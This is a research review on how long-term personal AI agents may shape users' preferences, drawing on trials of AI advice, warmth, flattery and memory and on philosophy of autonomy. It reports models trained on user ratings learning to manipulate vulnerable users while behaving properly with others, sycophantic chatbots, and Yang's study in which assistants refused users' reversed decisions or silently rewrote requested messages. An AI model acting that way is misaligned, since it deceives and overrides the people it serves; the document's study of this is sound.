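In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, Ruth stops using an app when it becomes worse than her other options. The value of those options, W, comes from outside the app, which protects her. A personal agent that also finds friends, courses and evenings out for her would help to determine W.

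Suppose the videos have become so hard to stop watching that she gains nothing from them overall, as happens in the earlier example when p is about 0.91. If the agent's other suggestions then get worse and W falls from 1 to 0.5, her calculated benefit from watching rises from 0 to 7.5. The videos haven't changed, so the increase comes only from her alternatives getting worse. She would keep watching, and the agent's makers could mistake that for satisfaction.

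The agent also produces the data it learns from. Suppose Ruth starts with a 0.4 probability of accepting either pottery or singing when the agent suggests it, and each suggestion raises the probability for that activity by 0.05. The agent happens to suggest pottery first, she says yes, and it keeps suggesting pottery because pottery has the better record. After ten suggestions, her probability of accepting pottery is 0.9, while for singing it is still 0.4. The agent now predicts her choices well, and Ruth may truly love pottery. But if the same process had started with singing, she would have come to favor singing, and the agent's predictions would have been just as accurate.

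*PersonaMem-v3* examined 1,554 records of how users' interest in a subject developed, taken from about a million real events. In 77% of them, the user kept coming back to the subject, which the paper treats as usually safe evidence of a long-term preference. That inference is reasonable if the user finds things in many ways, but weaker if one agent kept showing her the subject.

To find out what an agent has changed, researchers need to know what people would have chosen without it. Twitter once made such a comparison possible by keeping a random group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on an unpersonalized, chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to measure the effect of personalized ranking and found that it amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

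A similar group of people would have to go without personal agents for years. Companies could more easily have agents make a few suggestions at random and track the results. That would show how a single suggestion affected Ruth, but not the combined effect of ten years of suggestions.

Switching the agent off later wouldn't provide the missing comparison either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X that randomly assigned users to the ranked feed or a chronological one. Moving people to the ranked feed made their political opinions more conservative, but moving others off it had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because people on the ranked feed had started following conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. If Ruth gave up her agent after ten years, she would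 still have the friends, skills and tastes she had acquired with it.

Other people's agents would affect the comparison too. If they had steered most of Ruth's town toward pottery, a neighbor who had never used an agent might take it up to join her friends. Researchers who compared her with Ruth might conclude that Ruth's agent had made no difference.

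## Experiments on ideal preferences and repeated AI advice

Researchers have run several randomized experiments on recommendations and AI advice. The main ones lasted between a few minutes and four weeks. Most participants acted on the advice, and some grew attached to the chatbot, but their well-being hardly changed.

None of these experiments tested a personal agent. Participants had to start the interactions with the recommenders or chatbots, which did not act on their behalf outside the study.

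### Recommending what people would ideally want

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared a news article recommender that predicted what each person actually wanted to read with one that predicted what they would ideally want to read.

To build them, the researchers showed 898 people 52 social media posts about articles and asked about both kinds of preference. They then trained models to predict a person's answers for ten articles from that person's interest in the other 42. The predictions were rough. The article a model ranked first was among the person's top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

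In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to the 42 posts, and each received one recommended article. It was either chosen at random or matched to their predicted actual or ideal preference. The two predictions often picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. Recommendations based on ideal preferences were more likely to be personal finance tips, while those based on actual preferences were more likely to be about a paternity scandal.

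Participants could choose the recommended article or let the computer draw one of the ten at random. Whatever they chose, they all had to read and rate the recommended one, so the ratings did not come only from people who had wanted to read it. The ratings below are on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
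| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A platform that switched to ideal preferences would lose about 23% of its acceptances, but the amount people said they would pay would rise by 19%. An advertising company would care more about the lost acceptances, and a subscription company more about what people would pay. But no one in the experiment paid anything, and almost half the people in a pilot study said they wouldn't pay for such a service.

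The acceptance figures are also a warning for anyone designing an agent. When offered an article that suited their ideals, 60% of people chose a random one instead. They benefited from the recommendation because they had to read it, but an agent can't make Ruth go to choir. Suppose that only people who accept a suggestion benefit from it, and that the bottom of the scale means no benefit. The ideal recommender then produces 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 points of benefit per person, and the actual one produces 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14. The calculation is crude because a rating scale doesn't measure quantity, but it shows how refusals could cancel nearly all of the ideal recommender's advantage.

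Among people who turned down their recommendation but had to read it anyway, those given an ideal recommendation were more inclined to read similar articles again, by 0.27 points. Perhaps trying something worthwhile can make people want more of it, as Ruth hopes a few rehearsals would. But Khambatta and colleagues hadn't predicted this result, and there was only borderline evidence that people who accepted their recommendation differed from those who refused it.

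They had also picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them diverged widely, so the gains would probably be smaller for ordinary material. The Twitter study described earlier tested a related idea on posts from people's own feeds and had more mixed results. Both studies also concern short reading material. Someone who would ideally read about personal finance needs only two minutes to do it, which is far less time than the Tuesdays Ruth would give up.

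### Whether people follow advice and benefit from it

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found little sign of the extra care people might reasonably take with advice about their jobs or marriages, compared with an article. In July 2025 they had 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the British population, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

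Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The researchers used a model to rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and found that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as other advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% had followed the advice.

Discussing a problem didn't make people happier than the control group. Straight after the conversation, they scored 0.09 points lower on a combined measure of well-being, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In both groups, people who followed the advice were doing better than people who hadn't. That could mean the advice worked, or that people who are ready to change something both take advice and feel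 better.

Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether its advice was better than a friend's or no advice at all. The researchers also relied on people's own reports of what they did. They screened the chatbot's replies for potentially harmful advice, although they found it in only 0.09% of them.

The control group may be more relevant to Ruth than the people with problems. The chatbot's only instruction was to keep the conversation on the person's hobbies, but it gave about four pieces of advice for every ten exchanges, and 59.5% of the group later said they had followed its advice. A chatbot can apparently affect how people spend their free time without anyone designing it to. The changes may have been large or small, though, since following the advice could have meant taking up an instrument or only buying better strings for one.

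Luettgau and colleagues also tested personalization by giving some versions of the chatbot the person's questionnaire answers and demographic details. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People with a personalized chatbot had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than those without one, but they were still no better off than the control group.

### Repeated use or personalization?

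People use a personal agent repeatedly, and it knows more about them each time. If they come to trust it, the reason could be either the repeated use or the agent's growing knowledge of them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial designed to tell these explanations apart. In the trial, 992 people completed five daily conversations about their relationships, each lasting 15 to 20 minutes.

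The study randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group's chatbot started each day with no information about the person. The second group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. For the third group, an AI model turned each person's answers to a long questionnaire about personality, life events and hobbies into a profile, which the chatbot could consult from the first day.

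In simplified form, the analysis of the daily ratings fits this equation:

rating = a + b × s + c + d × s

Here s is the number of sessions since the first, and a is the average first-day rating when the chatbot remembers nothing. Repeated use changes the rating by b per session. Personalization shifts the first-day rating by c and adds d to the change per session, so c and d are zero for the group without personalization.

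For how close people felt to the chatbot, b was 0.15, c was −0.05 and d was 0.03. By the fifth session, repeated use had therefore added 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 points, and memory had added −0.05 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.07, which is too little to distinguish from zero. People also came to see the chatbot as more competent and more useful, again at much the same rate in all three groups.

The changes attributed to "repeated use" may not be due to the chatbot alone, because no group answered the same surveys without using one. People might rate almost anything differently by the fifth day of being asked about it. The analysis also excludes the nearly one-tenth of participants who quit, who may have warmed to the chatbot least.

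Personalization did affect disclosure. Over the week, the number of personal facts people shared rose faster in the memory group than among people whose chatbot didn't remember them, yet the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. The extra disclosure is useful to a company that wants data, and the user may not notice it.

At first, people were less willing to take advice from either personalized chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people found the chatbots' familiarity presumptuous. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so the wording of its instructions may be a better explanation. Luettgau and colleagues found instead that personal details made people more likely to follow advice. The two trials measured different things, since Akbulut's participants reported how receptive they felt that day and Luettgau's reported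 weeks later what they had done.

After five days, people in the first two groups were also less comfortable than before seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts. The group with profiles didn't show this decline. One possible interpretation is that a chatbot feels more like a friend and less like a machine when it recalls earlier conversations than when it works from a profile. If this is right, companies are giving agents the kind of memory that makes them more likely to compete with Ruth's friends.

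### Warmth and attachment over four weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, that made it seek a relationship with the user by joking, expressing emotions, claiming experiences and taking a personal interest. They added or subtracted this pattern at different strengths to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold to very warm.

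In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was down to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. They rated both as about equally helpful throughout.

However, participants grew more attached to the chatbot over the month, reporting more sadness at the end of conversations. Their sadness increased faster with warmer versions, although most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. About 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while finding it harder to part from. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person develops this pattern.

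People who used the warm versions were also more interested in future AI companionship, by 5.8 points out of 100. In a separate trial, one conversation had no clear effect on that interest a month later. The result for the warm versions is good evidence of a preference shift, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and adjusted for how much people had wanted AI companionship at the start. A company that measured demand after the month would find that customers wanted more warmth, partly because they had used its warm product.

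People were most attached to a moderately warm version, at half the maximum strength. The very warm one put them off. The median model released in 2025 was at a little over a quarter of the maximum by the researchers' measure, and models had been getting warmer each year.

Participants' health did not improve much. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. The study also randomly assigned people to talk about either personal matters or British politics, and those who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations did little harm and that people could have spent the time better. Comparisons with a group that had only one conversation support this, though people were not randomly assigned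 to that trial or the other.

Half of the chatbots could also see the user's earlier conversations. Users rated these chatbots 84 out of 100 for remembering, against 33 for the others. Memory made almost no difference to how much users liked the chatbot, how attached they felt to it or how healthy they were, but it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend than a tool.

So in three trials, with different chatbots and different kinds of personal information, personalization had little or no effect. The trials offer little evidence that memory, which some companies sell as an agent's main attraction, makes people happier, or that it makes them helpless, as critics argue. But these chatbots had only what people had entered in a questionnaire or said in a few short conversations. An agent that draws on ten years of someone's email might affect them quite differently.

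### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

In late 2025 and 2026, researchers began to look beyond the user's relationship with the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a flattering chatbot affects how people feel about their friends and families.

Researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship. All the chatbots used GPT-4o. That model tends to validate people by default, so the researchers added a second step to remove the validation from the neutral chatbot's replies.

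People with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that a random person from the flattering group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time. Both groups spent the same amount of time with others, so the difference was in how they viewed that time.

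The researchers' analysis suggests that people's satisfaction fell because they were comparing their friends with a chatbot that made them feel almost as well understood. People felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points if they used the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 if they used the flattering one. Those who used the flattering chatbot were also nearly as inclined to take personal questions to it as to the people close to them.

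The effect is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues treated this measure as exploratory. They also chose topics where flattery would matter most. But the chatbot had this effect without remembering anything about the person from one day to the next. Ruth's conductor has 40 singers to think about and sometimes sends curt emails. If her agent always understands her at once, she may begin to find him worse company than he is.

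In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those people said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. If companies let people pick their agent's personality, many will probably pick the flattering one.

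### What models learn from approval

A company may build a flattering agent by accident if it trains the agent on users' reactions. In the main early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation.

The models learned to manipulate and deceive vulnerable users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so checking typical conversations would not have revealed the problem. More safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad replies, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

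Simulated users respond as their designers tell them to, so the experiment showed that this can happen, but not how often. Later evidence from real people includes the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew and the logs in which Claude's users approved of risky conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked a warm chatbot best at the start, so training on first impressions is misleading even when nobody is vulnerable.

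Personal information could make the problem worse by showing a model what will please someone. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with invented user profiles and found that the effect of a profile depended on the model's role. When the models gave personal advice, a profile made their replies more validating and more hedged, but also more likely to question how the user had described the problem. In debates, a profile made the models more open to the user's opinion. One model was also tested in longer arguments, and it abandoned its position significantly more often when the other side appealed to personal experience.

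A personal agent combines these roles. Meta's Muse gives advice, but people also name it and text it as they would a friend. If Ruth asks it whether to quit the choir, it might draw on her profile to ask whether she is just tired. But the same profile might also make it more likely to drop that question if she argues with it for ten messages.

Kelley and Riedl also built 250 test scenarios in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, for example, someone who wants to get fit without injury but prefers extreme workouts. This is close to Ruth's situation. But GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, and a model's answer to one can't show whether a real person would reach the goal.

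### When an assistant overrides a change of mind

One danger is that an agent gives in too easily, and another is that it knows someone's history and won't let them depart from it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far of this second danger, a form of lock-in.

Yang first collected 118 public reports from users about how AI systems had handled their past conversations or their wishes. In one, a person asked for a final image prompt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. Such reports can't show how common the behavior is, because people mostly post about things that surprise them.

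Yang then tried to reproduce it with six models. In each run, a model spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. In most runs they agreed that the removal had been right, and the executive then asked for an email offering Alex the job back, without giving a reason. In other runs they favored Alex's return, and the executive asked for an announcement ruling it out.

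In a second scenario, a founder talked through plans to take a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. The table shows the results for both scenarios.

| Model | Wrote the message about Alex (of 45) | Changed its content, among those written | Faithful email to the board (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 |
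| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board) | 45 | 9 | 0 |

Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could still test wrote the message about Alex in all 130 attempts, so the conversation caused the resistance. With it, Claude usually withheld the message and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Kimi wrote the message in more than half of its runs, but when it resisted, it usually refused outright. DeepSeek nearly always wrote the message but often added unrequested apologies or self-blame.

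Asking someone to explain a sudden reversal isn't obviously a fault. A colleague who had just spent an hour agreeing that Alex should go might ask too, and the executive might be grateful. Changing the message without permission is harder to defend. In 36 of the 90 runs about the company, the model wrote an email saying the plan to go public was on hold, although the founder had dropped it.

Yang ran an experiment with 360 Americans to see what people do when this happens. Each played an investor who works with an AI assistant on a letter supporting a startup, then learns that the startup's main backer has withdrawn most of his money. They all decided to pull out too, and asked the assistant for a letter canceling their investment. The assistant's replies followed a script that differed between groups.

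When the assistant complied, 88% of people sent the cancellation. When it argued first, 47% to 60% did. Even politely asking whether they wanted its opinion reduced the figure to 61%. Everyone who sent a letter in these groups sent the one they had asked for.

Another group of 60 received a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. Nothing marked the change, though they could read the whole letter and ask for corrections. Forty-five sent the suspension letter and seven sent a cancellation. They were no more likely than the people whose assistant complied to say that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind.

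Of the 45 people who sent a suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they now wanted a suspension, so the assistant had not necessarily fooled them. Some may have noticed the change and liked it, and others may have adjusted their wishes to fit what they had sent. Many participants had no firm commitment to canceling, since 43% of the people whose assistant had complied also said at the end that they wanted a suspension. The clearest cases of people being fooled are the remaining 11 of the 45, who still said that they wanted to cancel. They make up 18% of the group.

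Suppose that after two winters Ruth asks her agent to tell the conductor she is leaving. Because she once wanted so much to sing, the agent writes instead that she is taking a break. She skims the message and sends it. The conductor keeps her place and emails her in September, and she either drifts back or feels guilty for not going. The agent's log records the message as a task completed with her approval.

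Yang studied single long conversations, not memory that carries over between conversations, so we don't know whether an agent's notes from two years ago would have the same effect. The experiment with people also used only one fictional investment, and participants couldn't edit the letter themselves. In HorizonBench, the test mentioned earlier, models kept using outdated preferences when a user hadn't stated the new one. Yang's models often failed to carry out the new decision even though it was stated plainly.

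Some people want an agent to hold them to their earlier decisions. One programmer in Yang's collection told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code, because they wanted to learn. When the programmer later asked for some, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. If Ruth asked her agent in October to ignore her excuses until Christmas, it would likewise be following her own instruction rather than its theory of who she is.

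### From four weeks to ten years

The trials of AI advice covered only a tiny part of the time for which people might use an agent.

| Trial | People | Conversations per person | Time covered | Share of ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 | 5 days | 0.1% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | 1 | 2–3 weeks | 0.5% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | up to 12 | 3 weeks | 0.6% |
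| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | about 20 | 4 weeks | 0.8% |

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also lists a 12-week trial on intimacy and the sharing of personal information, but twelve weeks is still only 2.3% of ten years. The hours of use differ even more. Participants in the four-week trial talked to their chatbot for about 1.7 to 3.3 hours in total, while someone who talks to an agent for ten minutes a day would spend more than 600 hours on it in ten years.

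Extending the trends doesn't solve this. In the four-week trial, the warm chatbots' lead shrank by about 0.36 points per conversation. If that continued, people would find the cold ones more engaging after about 12 more conversations, and far more engaging by the end of the year. The trend seems more likely to level off, but the data can't show where. Small effects could fade in the same way, or they could accumulate as Ruth's friends, skills and habits adjusted to them.

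Running the same trials for longer would be difficult. About 11% of participants dropped out of the four-week trial. At that rate, only around 22% would remain after a year, and they would be unusually interested in chatbots or in the payment. AI models would also change during a longer trial. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A ten-year trial would either test a model that had been out of use for years or let participants upgrade, and so test a series of models.

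Mitchell and colleagues argue that researchers should repeat established psychology questionnaires over time, which could track loneliness, dependence on the technology, confidence in one's own abilities, and values such as openness to change. They distinguish between measuring satisfaction and measuring a sense of growth and purpose, which matters here because a person could be content with an agent that never suggested anything difficult.

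They also want researchers to keep the conversations and link them to what happens to people. A gloomy message repeated every week for a year is a warning, even though a single one may mean nothing. Models could estimate a person's state from the conversations instead of questionnaires, but Mitchell and colleagues caution that such estimates can be biased and may not measure what they are meant to. Storing years of private conversation also puts privacy at risk, and people may talk differently when they know that researchers are reading.

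Researchers could not tell from any of these questionnaires whether Ruth joined a choir. To study agents as curators, they would also have to record what people took up, who first suggested it, what the agent considered and left out, and whether people were still doing it years later. They would still need a comparison group, both for this and to set the limits on influence that Kanwal and Tran propose.

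Researchers would need different participants as well. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 62% of participants had full-time or part-time jobs and 13% were looking for work. Only 39 of the 992 described themselves as outside paid work, for instance because they were retired, disabled or looking after a home. Retired people would be a sensible group to start with, since they already have free weekdays, and many will have them for years.

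## Philosophical arguments about relying on one adviser

"The Whispering Earring", a short story that Scott Alexander posted online as *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), describes a lifetime of relying on one adviser, which no trial of AI advice is likely to cover. A magical earring advises whoever wears it. Its advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have thought of, and it aims only at her own happiness. At first it advises her on major decisions, and later on breakfast. Eventually it dictates each movement of her muscles, and she follows by reflex.

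Wearers of the earring usually end up rich and loved, with large, happy families. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted taking its advice. But the earring's first suggestion is always to take it off. The priests who prepare dead wearers for burial find that the parts of the brain used for thinking have wasted away. A sage questions the earring for two hours, then removes it and recommends locking it in a vault.

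The story suggests an argument against following good advice all one's life. Each time, the wearer does better by following the advice than by ignoring it, so she always has a good reason to follow it. But if she always does, she will eventually make no decisions of her own, and her life will lack something important even though each choice was good. The earring's first piece of advice fits this reading because it is about whether to wear the earring at all, while its later advice is only about what to do next.

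### What the wearer loses

The missing thing might be skill. One of Alexander's readers asked whether the earring helps people's judgment to grow or prevents it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth's decisions score 50 and her agent's score 60. She would improve by 2 points a year if she decided for herself and learned from her mistakes, but she stays at 50 if she relies on the agent. The agent's advice will then always be better than her own judgment. Without it, though, she would have caught up after five years, and after ten her better recent decisions would have made up for the worse early ones.

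If the agent stayed far ahead of anything Ruth could learn, losing the skill might not matter. In a discussion of *Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, a 2026 defense of the earring, its author compared the earring to a wheelchair, which may weaken a man's legs but gets him around. The comparison works best for a device that never fails, but a company can raise an agent's price or withdraw it, and Ruth needs some judgment of her own to notice the agent's mistakes.

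Skill also matters when exercising it is the point of the activity. A commenter in the same discussion wrote that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a computer's moves, he would win more games but play less chess. Another found the earring tempting for practical tasks but did not want to wear it while playing a favorite video game. In a post-labor world, more of what people do would be like the video game, done for its own sake.

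Authorship, a person's control over what her life contains, is harder to give up. The earring's defender takes stimulants for attention deficit disorder and says they help him do what he already wanted. That is a good defense of an agent that fills in Ruth's membership form, but a weaker defense of one that decides she should sing, because the stimulants leave the choice of goals to him.

*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) raises a similar question about actions. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people act freely when they endorse the desires they act on. A willing addict and an unwilling addict take the same drug, but only the willing one endorses the craving. If an agent plans Ruth's week and carries out the plan, she may not feel that the actions are hers, and may blame the agent when something goes wrong.

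The most extreme possibility is that the wearer has lost her self, and the earring is living her life. *Contra* disputes this by appealing to Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which means that a person's memories, goals and character continue, whatever they are stored in. If wearers still behave like themselves after their brains have withered, the earring must be storing what the brain used to store. Critics reply that the earring makes better decisions than the wearer would have made, so it isn't a copy of her. Alexander asked a reader who didn't mind the trade whether they would swallow a worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and lived a similar but better life. Anyone who refuses must care who is living the life as well as how well it goes.

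Ruth could start to lose skill and authorship within months, even though an agent that suggests choirs is nowhere near replacing her. It therefore matters whether these would still be losses if she looked back and approved. For skill, her approval settles much of the question, because she has lost little if the agent is reliable and she never wanted to be good at planning.

A person's approval of her life doesn't settle whether she directed it, because her adviser may have produced that approval. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines that he is firmly opposed to adopting a child, and that the government changes his mind with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He adopts, comes to love the child, and is glad of what the government did even after he learns of its methods. His gratitude is sincere, but it doesn't show that he was running his own life. Requiring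 approval in advance would be too strict, because anyone who came to love something they had once disliked would fail the test.

In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul writes that living authentically partly involves discovering what it is like to choose and to live with the results, even when they are bad. On her view, an earring wearer would also miss this discovery, and Ruth would lose some of it if her agent spared her every dull choir.

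### Learning to value something new

The story leaves out aspiration, which for Ruth means learning to love choral singing. The philosopher Agnes Callard developed her account of aspiration for cases like Ruth's.

In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard rejects two simple explanations of how people come to care about new things. One is that outside forces shape them, but this doesn't account for the work it can take to learn to love music or philosophy. The other is that people decide to care. To decide sensibly, they would need to know beforehand why the thing was worth caring about, but they usually learn that only by doing it, just as Callard understood what a philosopher was only after she had become one.

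Callard herself argues that people learn new values, and that while learning them they act on what she calls proleptic reasons. Such a reason appeals partly to what the person cares about now and partly to what she will care about if she succeeds. A student might listen to classical music to get a good grade, yet feel embarrassed that the grade matters to her, because she is trying to become someone who listens for the sake of the music. Ruth might go to rehearsals to be around other people and also to find out what the older altos hear in the pieces. Callard contrasts this with ambition, in which a person thinks she knows exactly what she will get from reaching her goal, such as a million dollars.

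An agent could support Ruth's aspiration without choosing the value for her. In a passage from her book quoted in DemystifySci's *Become your future self*, Callard calls aspirants "characteristically needy people" because they can see that their own grasp of the value is insufficient. She thinks teachers should provide an environment in which students are likely to find what they can't yet describe. Ruth's agent could find her recordings, a patient singing teacher and a choir that welcomes beginners. Ruth would still have to listen and practice, and on Callard's account that work would make the value her own.

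Ruth's singing could still count as aspiration if the agent had been the first to mention it, since she could equally have heard about the choir from a cousin. But she would then have to start pursuing something herself. Callard says that a young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" isn't aspiring unless she is trying to find something more specific. By that standard, a person who takes up whatever her agent proposes each month is drifting, even if she ends up with good hobbies.

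Agents are usually built to start from a user's stated goal, which suits aspiration badly. Callard criticizes the idea that students are consumers who arrive at college knowing what they want to get out of it, and this design relies on the same assumption about users. If Ruth said she wanted to meet people and sing a bit, an agent might find her a karaoke night that fit her description perfectly, and she would never learn what she had missed.

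Flattery is also a particular danger. Callard says flatterers tell her that she is already exactly who she should be, which an aspirant must not believe. Praise and attendance streaks may help Ruth through her first winter, as grades help the music student. But she should be trying to outgrow these rewards, while a company that measured return visits would have a reason to keep supplying them.

An agent can't learn from Callard's account which values to support. She holds that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiring is a form of learning and people can't learn what isn't true. Playing the compulsive game in the earlier example therefore doesn't seem to count as aspiring, if there is nothing of value to learn from it. But a new player who hopes to discover what devoted players see in the game may feel just as Ruth does on her way to choir.

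### Choices that change the chooser

Paul is best known for her work on transformative experiences, which teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they value. Tasting durian for the first time teaches people something without changing their values. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who hear that the fruit smells like dead rats still can't know what they will think of it. Becoming a parent usually both teaches people something and changes their values. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) asks the reader to imagine an offer from Dracula to become a vampire. His followers warmly recommend it and think the choice is easy, but becoming vampires has already changed them.

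An agent could collect far more testimony than Dracula's followers offer. It might tell Ruth that 94% of people like her who joined a choir were glad a year later. But the choir had helped form the tastes by which those people judged it, and perhaps 94% of those who took up pottery were glad too. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the question of whether people are better off by their own judgment has no single answer in such cases, because they might be happy either way.

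Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) helps show when a user's approval is evidence that an agent chose well. The paper concerns nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. If Ruth asks for a choir that meets on Tuesdays, she has a clear preference and can judge whether the agent satisfied it. If she keeps staying at home on wet evenings and regretting it, she has a self-control problem and can judge whether a reminder helped. But if she would be content with either singing or pottery, depending on which the agent suggested, her approval can't show that it chose well. An agent that earned commissions on pottery classes could suggest pottery every time, and users like her would be sincerely satisfied.

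Callard thinks big changes are more gradual than Paul's examples suggest. People who decide to become parents approach it gradually, according to Thomason's review of *Aspiration*, by imagining parenthood, trying to learn about it and spending time with children. Ruth can likewise go to three rehearsals and stop. Most pastimes are therefore less worrying than Dracula's offer, although an agent that is present at every small step has more chances to influence her.

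In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew proposes that people treat themselves as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision but has to give the others some weight, unless their values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may have a special claim. If Ruth practiced scales for two winters and is now considering quitting, she shouldn't ignore the past self who practiced.

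This approach can rule out a choice that the person would approve of both before and after making it. In one of Pettigrew's examples, he values becoming a parent at 128 and staying child-free at 120. If he became a parent, those values would fall to 12 and 8. He would prefer parenthood at both times, yet it would leave him with a life he valued very little. If his present values get three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 99 and staying child-free scores 120. An agent could do similar harm by making Ruth so critical that she enjoyed every choir less, even if she still preferred singing to anything else.

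Many people have never decided how much their future selves should count. Pettigrew thinks a government may steer such people only toward choices they would favor if they thought the question through, and only if it has strong evidence that they would. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' goals, and he suggests that the same objection may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life.

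A company whose agent found most of Ruth's friends and pastimes would fit that description. It would have better evidence about her than a government has, but it could also influence how much weight she gives to each of her possible future selves. Pettigrew notes that people often give more weight to future selves in whom they recognize themselves. An agent that kept telling Ruth she was a singer at heart could lead her to give more weight to a future self who is a singer.

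### Pursuits that are worthless or unloved

Paul and Pettigrew both start from what people value at one time or another. The philosopher Susan Wolf adds a standard that doesn't depend entirely on the person's own attitudes. In her 2010 book *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, she argues that meaning comes from loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way. On this view, someone who spends her life happily copying out *War and Peace* by hand doesn't get meaning from it, because the activity isn't worthy of her love, and neither does someone who does valuable work she doesn't care about.

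An agent could therefore fail Ruth by steering her to the compulsive game, which she would come to love, or, because singing is good for people, by keeping her in a choir she found dreary. Counting return visits might reveal the problem with the choir, since she would probably stop going, but not the problem with the game. An agent that followed people's ideals could make the opposite mistake, because people may not enjoy what suits their ideals, as Khambatta and colleagues found.

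Someone would have to judge which pursuits are worthwhile, and Wolf admits she has no complete theory of this. One company ranking hobbies for millions of people would be alarming. The company could still avoid promoting a game that most of its players wish they could stop playing, and otherwise leave people's tastes alone.

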